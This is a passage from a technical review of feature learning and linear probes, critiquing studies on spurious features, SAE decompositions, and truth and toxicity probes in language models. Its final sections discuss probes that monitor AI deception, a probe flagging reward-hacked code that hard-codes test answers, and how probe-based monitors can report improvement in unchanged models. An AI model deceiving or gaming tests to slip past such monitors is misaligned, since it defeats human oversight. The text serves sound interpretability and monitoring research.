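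A weakness of this work is that the researchers built the features themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, criticise the lack of a general definition of a feature and offer a rigorous account for networks with one hidden layer. A feature's scale also matters. In the synthetic data of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, networks did not use a simple feature when its values were small, and relied instead on an alternating feature with widely spaced values. There is good evidence that networks favour simpler features when the features are comparable in size, but they do not always rely on the simplest one.

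### How one feature starves another

A feature that a network learns early can also slow the learning of others. Once one feature gives an example a high score on the correct side, the example contributes little to the updates of any weight, including the weights of features the network has yet to learn. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for this, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it in *Gradient Starvation*.

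Suppose the two features with values of ±10 and ±1 both start with a weight of zero, and the learning rate, which scales each step, is 0.001. If the classifier uses only the ±1 feature, that feature's weight reaches 0.44 after 1,000 steps and 4.57 after 100,000. If it uses both features, the same weight reaches only 0.045 and 0.091.

Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features differ in strength and occur in some of the same examples. They assume a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters. The features in the proof are directions computed from the network's gradients, and they need not correspond to properties such as colour or shape.

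In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two interlocking groups of points in the plane. Its boundary was curved and used both coordinates. When the groups were slightly farther apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training longer, using the Adam optimizer and adding the usual weight penalties did not change this. The result is consistent with the maximum-margin theorem, because a boundary can have a wide margin in latent space and a narrow one in input space.

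As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues penalise the square of the score instead of the size of the weights. This keeps scores moderate, so examples continue to influence the weights of weaker features. They tested the penalty on the task of telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. This version of the penalty had four settings to tune.

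Their other main test is harder to interpret. In a set of coloured digits, colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images, and shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. An ordinary network scored 24% on the test images and one with the penalty scored 68%. Colour was the better guide in the training data, so even an ideal classifier for those data would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and would do very badly on the test. The ordinary network's failure is therefore not evidence of starvation. The penalised network had also learned colour, as it was right only 9% of the time on images that contained only colour. It did better on the full images because colour no longer outweighed shape. Pezeshki and colleagues note that they tuned all methods with access to the test conditions, which are normally unavailable.

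### Predictive features and available features

Explaining such results requires separating how well a feature predicts the class from how easily a network can extract it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did this in *What shapes feature representations?* with inputs of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could compute, and the other 16 contained a hard one based on XOR. They kept the hard feature matching the label in 90% of examples and varied how often the easy one did. The network preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label in only 80% of examples.

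In this experiment, a probe could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it. When the network wasn't using the feature, it therefore seemed to lack a usable representation of it, which is a different failure from representing the feature but giving it a small weight in the final layer.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which two properties predicted the class equally well. After training, probes could decode colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. The order was the same before training, so the untrained network already indicated which feature it would favour. Sometimes training made the less favoured feature harder to decode than before, even though that feature predicted the class perfectly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024)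 used this design with slightly simpler shapes and textures, and its title names learning order and position as further influences.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the reliability and availability of features separately. A "core" feature had the right sign for the class in 90% of examples. A "shortcut" feature was less reliable but more available, usually because they had multiplied its values by a large number. They compared how much a trained network relied on the shortcut with how much the best possible classifier would. When the shortcut was right in 85% of cases and 64 times as large as the core feature, networks with rectifiers relied on it more than the best classifier would, and the excess was greater in deeper networks. Linear models relied on it about as much as the best classifier would.

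This seems to conflict with the example of ±10 and ±1, where a linear classifier relies almost entirely on the larger feature. But the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap, so no hyperplane separates them and the loss has a single best weight vector of finite length. Multiplying a feature by 64 makes its best weight 64 times smaller and leaves the decisions unchanged. When the classes are separable, the loss does not determine a single hyperplane, and the size of the feature can determine which one training finds.

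Hermann and colleagues also offer a proof that linear networks have no bias towards available features while rectifier networks do, but their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The linear half proves less than it seems to, because for two equally predictive features with average values of ±10 and ±1, the linear function in the theorem is proportional to 10x₁ + x₂, which again gives the first feature 99% of a typical score. They count the network as unbiased because it can learn only this function, up to an overall factor, so changing a feature's scale slightly cannot change the function's form.

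Availability also affects networks trained on images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, whose colours predicted the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on its colour, even if the square's colour was more reliable. This may partly explain why backgrounds influence image classifiers, since backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the object. Shrinking the background in photographs of birds, or removing its colour, improved accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings.

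An image's background is a typical spurious feature, meaning it correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many failures of neural networks come from relying on such features, and that animals and students take similar shortcuts.

### Refitting only the last hyperplane

If a network follows the background, it may have failed to learn what the object looks like, or it may have learned this and given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the usual training set 95% of the birds have the matching background. The table gives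 accuracy for the worst-served group, on test images with backgrounds and on birds against plain grey:

| Training images | With backgrounds | On grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was shown no birds against the wrong background during this training, and it usually misclassified the group it did worst on. It still recognised birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It resembles the classifier with values of ±10 and ±1, where the weaker feature could determine the class only if the stronger one was missing. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that scores on Waterbirds were close to the sum of a score for the bird alone and one for the background alone, so it is reasonable here to divide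 a score into contributions from the bird and the background.

However, unfamiliar or distracting backgrounds may account for some of the errors in the last row. A network trained on grey backgrounds scored only 75.2% on the full images, about the same as the network in the second row, even though it could not have learned the link between bird and background from its training images.

Kirichenko and colleagues then kept the earlier layers and fitted a new last layer on a small set of held-out images in which every combination of class and spurious feature was equally common. In the example of ±10 and ±1, this corresponds to adding positive examples at (−10, 1) and negative ones at (10, −1). The maximum-margin weight vector then changes from (10, 1)/101 to (0, 1), so the second feature's share of the score rises from 1% to 100%, although its values are still ±1.

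They tried the method on two image tasks, Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, and two language tasks. One language task was to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, with words such as "never" as the spurious feature. The other was to decide whether a comment was toxic, and the spurious features were mentions of groups such as Christians or women.

| Task | Worst group, original | Worst group, refitted | Average, original | Average, refitted |
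|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The refitted classifiers had information about the groups that the original ones lacked, so a fairer comparison is with Group DRO, which uses group labels to train the whole network. Its worst-group accuracies were 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%, in the same order. Refitting only the hyperplane therefore worked about as well as training the whole network, except on the sentence pairs, where its worst-group accuracy was three percentage points lower.

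Average accuracy fell because background and gender help to predict the class in the usual data. The method also needs held-out examples. Refitting on the original training images worked less well, perhaps because the network had already memorised the unusual ones. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Qiu and others later weighted held-out training examples by their loss instead of using a balanced set, which reduced the need for group labels.

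These results narrow the claim of Shah and colleagues but don't refute it. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with stacked images, placing digits above other digits, clothes or vehicles. When the top digit matched the class in every training image, the network misclassified every image in the worst group. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy for the lower digits and the clothes, but not for the vehicles. When the top digit matched the class in 99% or 95% of the images, the new layer did well on all three. A network therefore seems to ignore a complex feature completely only when a simple feature always matches the class in training and is much easier to learn.

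Like any probe, a refitted last layer shows which features can be read from the network's representation, but not which ones the original hyperplane used. The test with grey backgrounds is better evidence of what the hyperplane used because it left the last layer unchanged. Neither result shows where the features came from. The Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so it may have learned bird features before it saw this task. The networks for the stacked images had no such pretraining, so they are better evidence that a network can learn a feature during training and still hardly use it.

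Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards, such as ResNet-50 and BERT, so the figures may not hold for recent large models. Even in ResNet-50, the last layer accounts for only part of some preferences. When texture and shape conflict, a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies by shape in 21% of decisions. Refitting its last layer on images with misleading textures raised this to 34% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 65%. Training all the layers on the same images raised the share of decisions based on shape to 81%.

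## Which features a probe reads in a language model, and whether the model uses them

A language model's last layer predicts the next token, not properties such as truthfulness or deception. Researchers who want to detect such a property usually fit a probe to a middle layer, where the model has no hyperplane for it. They therefore can't compare the probe's hyperplane with the model's own, as they could after refitting a classifier's last layer. To find out whether the model uses the features a probe reads, they split the probe's score into features and test whether removing them changes the model's answers.

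### Splitting a probe's score into dictionary features

Since many single units respond to a mixture of concepts, most researchers use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on, usually with one linear step followed by a rectifier or by a rule that keeps only the k largest values. Its decoder has a fixed direction d_i for each feature and a constant vector c, and it rebuilds the activations as

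ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training brings ĥ close to h, while either a penalty on the feature activations or the limit of k active features keeps most activations at zero. Researchers name the features only after training, by looking at the texts in which they are active.

If e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, a probe with weight vector w has the score

w·h + b = Σ f_i(w·d_i) + (w·c + b) + w·e

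The term in the second pair of brackets is the same for every input. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) leaves out this term and the error, and breaks down a probe using the approximation w·h ≈ Σ f_i(w·d_i). Each w·d_i acts as a weight, and f_i(w·d_i) is the feature's contribution measured from zero. Zero is a more natural reference point for an SAE feature than for a unit, because most SAE features are zero for most inputs.

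With the probe w = (3, 4) and the earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the features' weights are 3, 4 and 5. The dot product of w and h = (3, 4) is 25. Depending on how the encoder represents h, either the third feature contributes all 25, or the first two contribute 9 and 16. A penalty on the sum of the feature activations favours the third feature alone, because its activation is 5, while the other two activations add up to 7.

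Ranking features by |w·d_i| ignores how often and how strongly they are active. Suppose feature A has w·d_A = 5 and is active in one input in 1,000, at a strength of 2. Feature B has w·d_B = 1 and is active in half of all inputs, at a strength of 4. A ranks first, but removing it would change the score of only one input in 1,000. Its average contribution is 5 · 2/1,000 = 0.01, while B's is 1 · 4/2 = 2.

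### A truth probe in Gemma-2-9B

Tiwari and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from 2024. The model read factual statements, for example about cities or chemical elements, and had to answer "True" or "False" under an instruction to give the wrong answer. The probe's direction came from a regression of the activations on two properties of the statement, whether it is true and whether it contains a negation. The probe uses only the part for truth. It separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. (The AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

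Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways, by |w·d_i| and by how sensitive the model's answer is to each feature. They measured sensitivity as the slope of the answer score, which is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", with respect to the feature's activation. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Two random rankings would share 0.6 on average, so the overlap is real but small.

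They then subtracted f_i·d_i from the activations for each feature in a chosen set, let the model continue, and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high in both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown. In a further comparison, every set had 16 features:

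| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Highest \|w·d_i\| | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 5% |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The gap between the shared and probe-only features is partly due to how they were selected. The answer had to be sensitive to a feature for it to count as shared, while probe-only features could not be among those the answer was most sensitive to, so the shared features would be expected to matter more. But sensitivity alone does not explain the result, since removing the 16 features the answer was most sensitive to flipped only 5.4% of answers. Sensitivity, like w·d_i, is a rate per unit of activation, and a feature that is usually close to zero has little activation to remove. Tiwari and colleagues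 suggest that the shared features do better because they are both active and aligned with the probe. However, neither ranking accounts for activation, and the sensitivity ranking was almost uncorrelated with activation (0.07).

The first row of the table is the most informative, because Tiwari and colleagues chose those features without looking at the model's answers. They multiplied each feature's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, and trained these numbers to reproduce the probe's score while keeping their sum small. The 16 features with the highest numbers included only 3 of the 16 with the highest |w·d_i|, yet removing them flipped almost three times as many answers as removing the 16 with the highest |w·d_i|. The features that make up most of the probe's score therefore do influence the model here. Ranking by weight alone fails to find them, as Tiwari and colleagues say, though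 their title suggests a more general failure. Their method also measures contributions relative to zero, so it may select features that add the same amount to every score and don't help separate true from false.

Projecting the probe direction out of the activations flipped 18.1% of the answers. Removing the 16 shared features flipped two thirds as many, so Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these features localise the direction's effect. This is doubtful, because removing the shared features changes the probe's score by only 5%, while the projection removes the score entirely. Such a small change along the probe direction should flip far fewer answers. Most of the shared features' effect probably comes from the parts of their directions perpendicular to the probe direction, which don't affect the probe's score.

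Answers also changed from "True" to "False" at only about three times the rate of the reverse. In a sample of 800 statements, the model had answered "True" to 710 and "False" to 90. Of the "True" answers, 86 (12%) changed, compared with 4 (4%) of the "False" answers. Tiwari and colleagues take this asymmetry as a mark of causal features, but the counts differ twentyfold largely because the model had answered "True" far more often.

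Further checks support the order of the groups but show a smaller gap between them. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only ones flipped 8.5%. The random features are a weak control, because most SAE features are inactive at any given token and removing them has no effect. The share of answers flipped also varied by topic, from 24% for statements about Spanish–English translation to none for those about classes of animals. It peaked at 31% when 96 shared features were removed and fell to 10% with 126, as the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

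### The part of the score that the dictionary misses

The SAE in these experiments reconstructs the activations with an average normalised squared error of 0.21. The part of the probe's score that the reconstruction misses, w·e, can still be large if the error e lies mostly along the probe's weight vector w.

This happened with a second probe, described in the appendix, which reads the activations of another model, Qwen3-8B. It detects code that passes visible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE preserved only 26% of this probe's score. Removing 50 features changed 33% of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but only 2% on the real ones. Tiwari and colleagues therefore excluded this probe from the main analysis. They report no such percentage for the truth probe, so it is unclear how much of that probe's score the SAE preserves.

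The appendix also explains why they did not use a truth probe fitted by logistic regression. They tried four strengths of the penalty on large weights, and all four probes classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly. But the probe with no penalty and the one with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of their top 30 features. When many hyperplanes separate the classes, the features a probe relies on depend on the penalty strength, which hardly affects its accuracy. The regression direction has no such setting, which makes it convenient, but it is not necessarily the direction the model uses.

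### Tracing a probe's score back through the network

Tiwari and colleagues worked within one layer. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, follow a probe's score back to the features in earlier layers that produced it. They call the method Concept-Targeted Attribution. It adapts an existing technique that explains why a model favours a particular next token, and replaces the token's score with the probe's. For a single prompt, it works as follows:

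1. A transcoder replaces the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts that part's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single vector. In the version used here, a feature can also contribute to later layers directly.
2. The other non-linear steps, such as the attention that moves information between tokens, stay fixed at the values they had for this prompt. The effect of one feature on a later one, or on the probe's score, then becomes linear.
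3. The method carries each feature's direction forward through this linear map and takes its dot product with the probe's direction. Without any layers in between, this would be the product w·d_i again.
4. It keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect and drops the rest.

The result is a graph of features and the connections between them. Palit and colleagues built such graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each probe, they traced the difference between the class averages, which earlier sections called a pattern, but they measured accuracy with a different direction, corrected for how the activations vary together. For example, the toxicity probe's 90% accuracy in Gemma is for the corrected direction, not the one they traced.

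The paper also reports that the four concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, with cosines of at most 0.069, and treats this as a property of the model. But its method first applies Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes directions perpendicular whatever the angles between them were before. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. The procedure subtracts from the second vector its projection onto the first, (0.6, 0), and leaves (0, 0.8), which is perpendicular to (1, 0). Only the cosines before orthogonalisation could show whether the model itself represents these concepts in nearly perpendicular directions.

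### Features for the probe and features for the next token

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues compared the graph for the probe with the graph for the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph, or in both, and recorded the probe's score and how often the most likely next token changed. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Concept | Score with nothing removed | Only in the probe's graph | Only in the token's graph | In both graphs |
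|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% changed | 101.8, 100% changed | 36.5, 38% changed |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% changed | 28.7, 100% changed | 0.6, 30% changed |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% changed | −20.9, 92% changed | −11.2, 17% changed |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% changed | 41.8, 100% changed | 2.9, 67% changed |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model represents a concept internally and produces output through separate mechanisms. Their results for toxicity and sentiment are clear but do not fully support this conclusion. Features that appear only in the probe's graph had already scored as unimportant for the next token, so the test mainly confirms that the method predicts the effect of removing them. Palit and colleagues also did not compare these sets with random sets of the same size, although each set contained 130 to 540 features.

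A single next token is also a narrow measure of output. In one of their examples, a report quotes a toxic message from a platform, and the model continues with "removed". The toxicity of the quotation may have little effect on that word but change what the model writes a sentence later. Tiwari and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the model about the property their probe reads.

Truthfulness fits the conclusion least well. Removing the features that only the probe's graph contained lowered the truth score by 29% and still changed a quarter of the next tokens. Removing the features in both graphs lowered the score by 93% and changed two thirds of the tokens. Gemma-2-2B therefore seems to use much of what the truth probe reads. This agrees with the stronger half of the evidence from Tiwari and colleagues, in which the features that contributed most to the truth probe also flipped the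 most answers.

The smaller Llama model adds little evidence. Its truth probe was right only 55% of the time, and removing the roughly 11 features unique to that probe did not change the score. For sentiment, Palit and colleagues' figures show that removing the probe's own features increased the size of the score, from −0.47 to 2.40, although they say the size fell as expected. The next-token features behaved as they had in Gemma.

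The shape of the graphs also predicted how accurate a probe was at each layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91 in Gemma. Some of this correlation may come from the similarity of neighbouring layers, whose graphs overlapped by about 90% from the middle of the network onwards. A layer could be in the training set while its neighbour was in the test set. In Llama, the correlation fell to 0.34 after the researchers removed the differences between concepts, and its confidence interval included zero.

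The traced features are most useful for describing what a probe responds to. Two features from the first layer, one for insults about intelligence and one for slurs and swear words, largely determined the toxicity probe's score. The truthfulness and reasoning probes, however, may have learned partly to recognise the datasets their examples came from. An influential feature for truthfulness responded to place names, which are common in the test statements because one source consists of claims about cities. A reasoning feature responded to choices such as "formal or casual", and appeared in 71 of the prompts meant to require reasoning and in none of those meant to require only memory.

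### Probes that read the format

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems each from three collections that researchers associate with deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 classified the problems by kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. This doesn't show that the probe detected the reasoning itself, because each kind came from a single collection, and the probe could have recognised the collection by its vocabulary or layout. For example, two collections had four answer options per question, and the third had two.

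To decide between these explanations, Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to remove the effects of the collection, the number of options and the response length from the activations. Probe accuracy fell to 33.5%, which is chance for three classes. They conclude that the format produced the entire separation.

The regression cannot support that conclusion. The labels for collection and kind of reasoning are identical, so regressing out the collection removed exactly what the probe had to predict. It made the average activations of the three classes nearly equal, so a linear probe fails for the same reason as after LEACE. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model had represented the kind of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the regression may have removed genuine signal. They leave the more useful version, which removes only the number of options and the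 length, to later work.

The other tests are suggestive at best. When restricted to the two collections with four options, the probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options was not its only cue. Using only the number of options reportedly gave an accuracy of 33.3%. This is puzzling, because the number of options identifies one of the three equal classes, which should allow about 67%. Pushing the activations from one kind of reasoning towards another corrected 40% of wrong answers, compared with 32% for random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, but the comparison used at most 15 problems, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

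If a probe's two classes come from different collections, the probe may learn to tell the collections apart instead of detecting the intended feature, whatever the model. The control tasks described earlier would not reveal this problem, because the probe hasn't memorised anything and works on new examples from the same collections. A probe for deception would have this problem if its honest examples were encyclopaedia sentences and its deceptive ones were role-play. The remedy is to collect both classes in the same format, or to test the probe on a collection it wasn't trained on.

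### When few texts carry the signal

A probe that scores perfectly in a test can also perform poorly in use, even if the model hasn't changed. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes for gender, race, religion and age in six language models. On pairs of sentences that differ only in a demographic word, such as "man" and "woman", the probes had an AUC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of the sentences contained such a word, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73.

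They explain the drop with a formula. Let α be the share of texts that carry a marker, let s be the distance between the two marked groups in standard deviations, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. The highest possible AUC is

α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + ½(1 − α)²

The three terms cover drawing two marked texts, one marked and one neutral text, and two neutral texts. The probe can only guess how to rank two neutral texts. The measured values of s were between 8 and 40, so both values of Φ are practically 1. With α = 0.3, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755, slightly above the measured results, as expected of an upper limit. Hai and Li show that under their assumptions no other classifier could do better, so a more complex probe would not help.

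The drop is not very surprising, because Hai and Li gave the neutral sentences random labels, which no probe can predict. In practice, one would more likely treat neutral texts as a separate class. The perfect score is also little evidence of bias in the usual sense, since any model that understands English has to represent the difference between "man" and "woman". Nor can AUC rank models whose separation s is above about 4, because they all score close to 1. Rewriting the sentences more naturally lowered s for gender in Qwen2.5-7B from 8.3 to 2.8, while the AUC only fell to 0.984.

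The theory is more useful for interpreting negative results. If a probe has learned nothing, its AUC on n test examples, half of them positive, varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). With 300 texts this is 0.033, so an AUC has to exceed about 0.555 to count as better than chance at the usual 5% level. When the marked groups are far apart and α, the share of texts that carry the signal, is small, the formula gives an AUC of about 0.5 + α. An audit of 300 texts therefore has only a 50% chance of detecting even the clearest signal if about 5.5% of the texts carry it. If fewer do, the audit is too small for an AUC near 0.5 to show that the model is unbiased.

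False alarms are possible too. An earlier version of Hai and Li's test repeated the cross-validation five times on the same texts and treated the results as independent. On artificial data with no signal, it detected a signal in 22–37% of cases instead of the intended 5%. They corrected this by requiring a larger deviation from 0.5.

### New combinations of features

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a concept can have its own direction even when no hyperplane separates the inputs that contain it from the rest. This can happen when a model represents more concepts than its latent space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

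Three concepts in two dimensions are enough for an example. Let their directions be (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and let each concept be present or absent, with at most two present at once. A probe has to detect concept 1. Its training examples include every case except the combination of concepts 1 and 3:

| Concepts present | Latent point | Correct class | Probe score, h₁ − ½h₂ − 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
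| None | (0, 0) | Negative | −0.6 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | Positive | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | Negative | −0.4 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | Negative | −1.6 |
| 1 and 2 | (1.6, 0.8) | Positive | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1.6) | Negative | −1.4 |
| 1 and 3 (new) | (0.4, 0.8) | Positive | −0.6 |

The probe classifies all the training cases correctly and the new one incorrectly. No hyperplane can classify all of these cases correctly, because the new point, (0.4, 0.8), lies on the line segment between two negative points, (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8). Any line with both of these on its negative side has the new point there too. But all seven points are different, so a non-linear method given the three directions could still identify which concepts are present.

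Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million concepts, 100 of them active at a time, takes about 920 dimensions with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical language model has 4,096. The estimates leave out constant factors that nobody knows for real models, so they indicate the scale of the difference but can't show whether a given model has too few dimensions for linear recovery.

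In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes on data that lacked certain combinations of concepts, then tested them on those combinations. With up to 500 concepts, a linear probe was 83% accurate. Sparse coding, which learns a dictionary and then searches for the best combination of features separately for each input, reached 92%, and the same search reached about 97% when it used the true dictionary. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the linear probe. To find out why, the researchers kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the slower search used in sparse coding. This hardly helped, because many of the directions in the dictionary were wrong. With thousands of concepts, sparse coding also failed to learn a good dictionary.

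When a probe's score is broken down into terms f_i(w·d_i), wrong directions d_i are a more serious problem than a large reconstruction error, because the terms can add up to nearly the right total even if none of them belongs to a real feature. How often this happens in language models is unknown. The evidence for failure on new combinations comes only from simulated data, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public test withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

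### Probes on activations and probes on SAE features

If SAE features matched concepts well, a probe fitted to them should do at least as well as one fitted to the activations, and should need fewer inputs. Kantamneni, Engels and others tested this in 2025 and found no consistent advantage for the SAE features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight text-classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic:

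| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE features | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Sparse coding features | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The differences are small, and all the test texts resembled the training texts, which is when an ordinary probe is least likely to fail. A better dictionary may still help, since the SAE features did worse than sparse coding on all eight tasks in Gemma, but accuracy is not currently a reason to prefer SAE features.

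The advantage of SAE features is that people can inspect them. Someone who sees that a truth probe depends on a feature for place names can remove that feature and test the probe again, which is hard to do with thousands of unlabelled weights. But people assign the labels by looking at examples, and the code probe shows that most of a useful signal can lie outside the dictionary. It seems sensible to use the activations for detection and the SAE features to look for mistakes in what the probe has learned.

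### Relying on a probe for truth or deception

A probe's purpose determines whether it has to read features that the model uses. A probe for detecting deception can rely on a feature that plays no part in the deception, as long as the two continue to occur together. Testing such a probe on new topics, formats and combinations of concepts therefore matters more than ablation.

A truth probe cannot detect deception on its own. In the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, the probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly, although the model, following its instructions, gave the factually wrong answer in 60% of cases. For a false statement, the probe's score is low whether the model answers "False" honestly or "True" dishonestly. Detecting a lie requires comparing the score with the model's answer, and even that would not distinguish lies from mistakes if the probe tracks what is true rather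 than what the model believes.

Real deception may also be rare in the available data. The 2026 study *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* defends, as its title indicates, using probes when positives are scarce, but scarcity also makes a probe harder to check. If a test set has n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the AUC of a probe that performs at chance has variance (n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12·n₊·n₋), a standard result that Hai and Li use. With 10 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers, the standard deviation is 0.09, so a probe needs an AUC of about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. Adding 10,000 honest answers would hardly change this, because the standard deviation depends almost entirely on the number of deceptive answers when they are so few.

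Changing a probe's score does not necessarily change the model's behaviour, so a changed score is not enough to certify that the behaviour has changed. Removing the whole truth direction from Gemma-2-9B left 82% of its answers unchanged. In the toxicity results, removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the toxicity score by 60% but did not change the next token for any prompt. If further training had a similar effect, a monitor based on this probe would report a large improvement in a model that behaved exactly as before.
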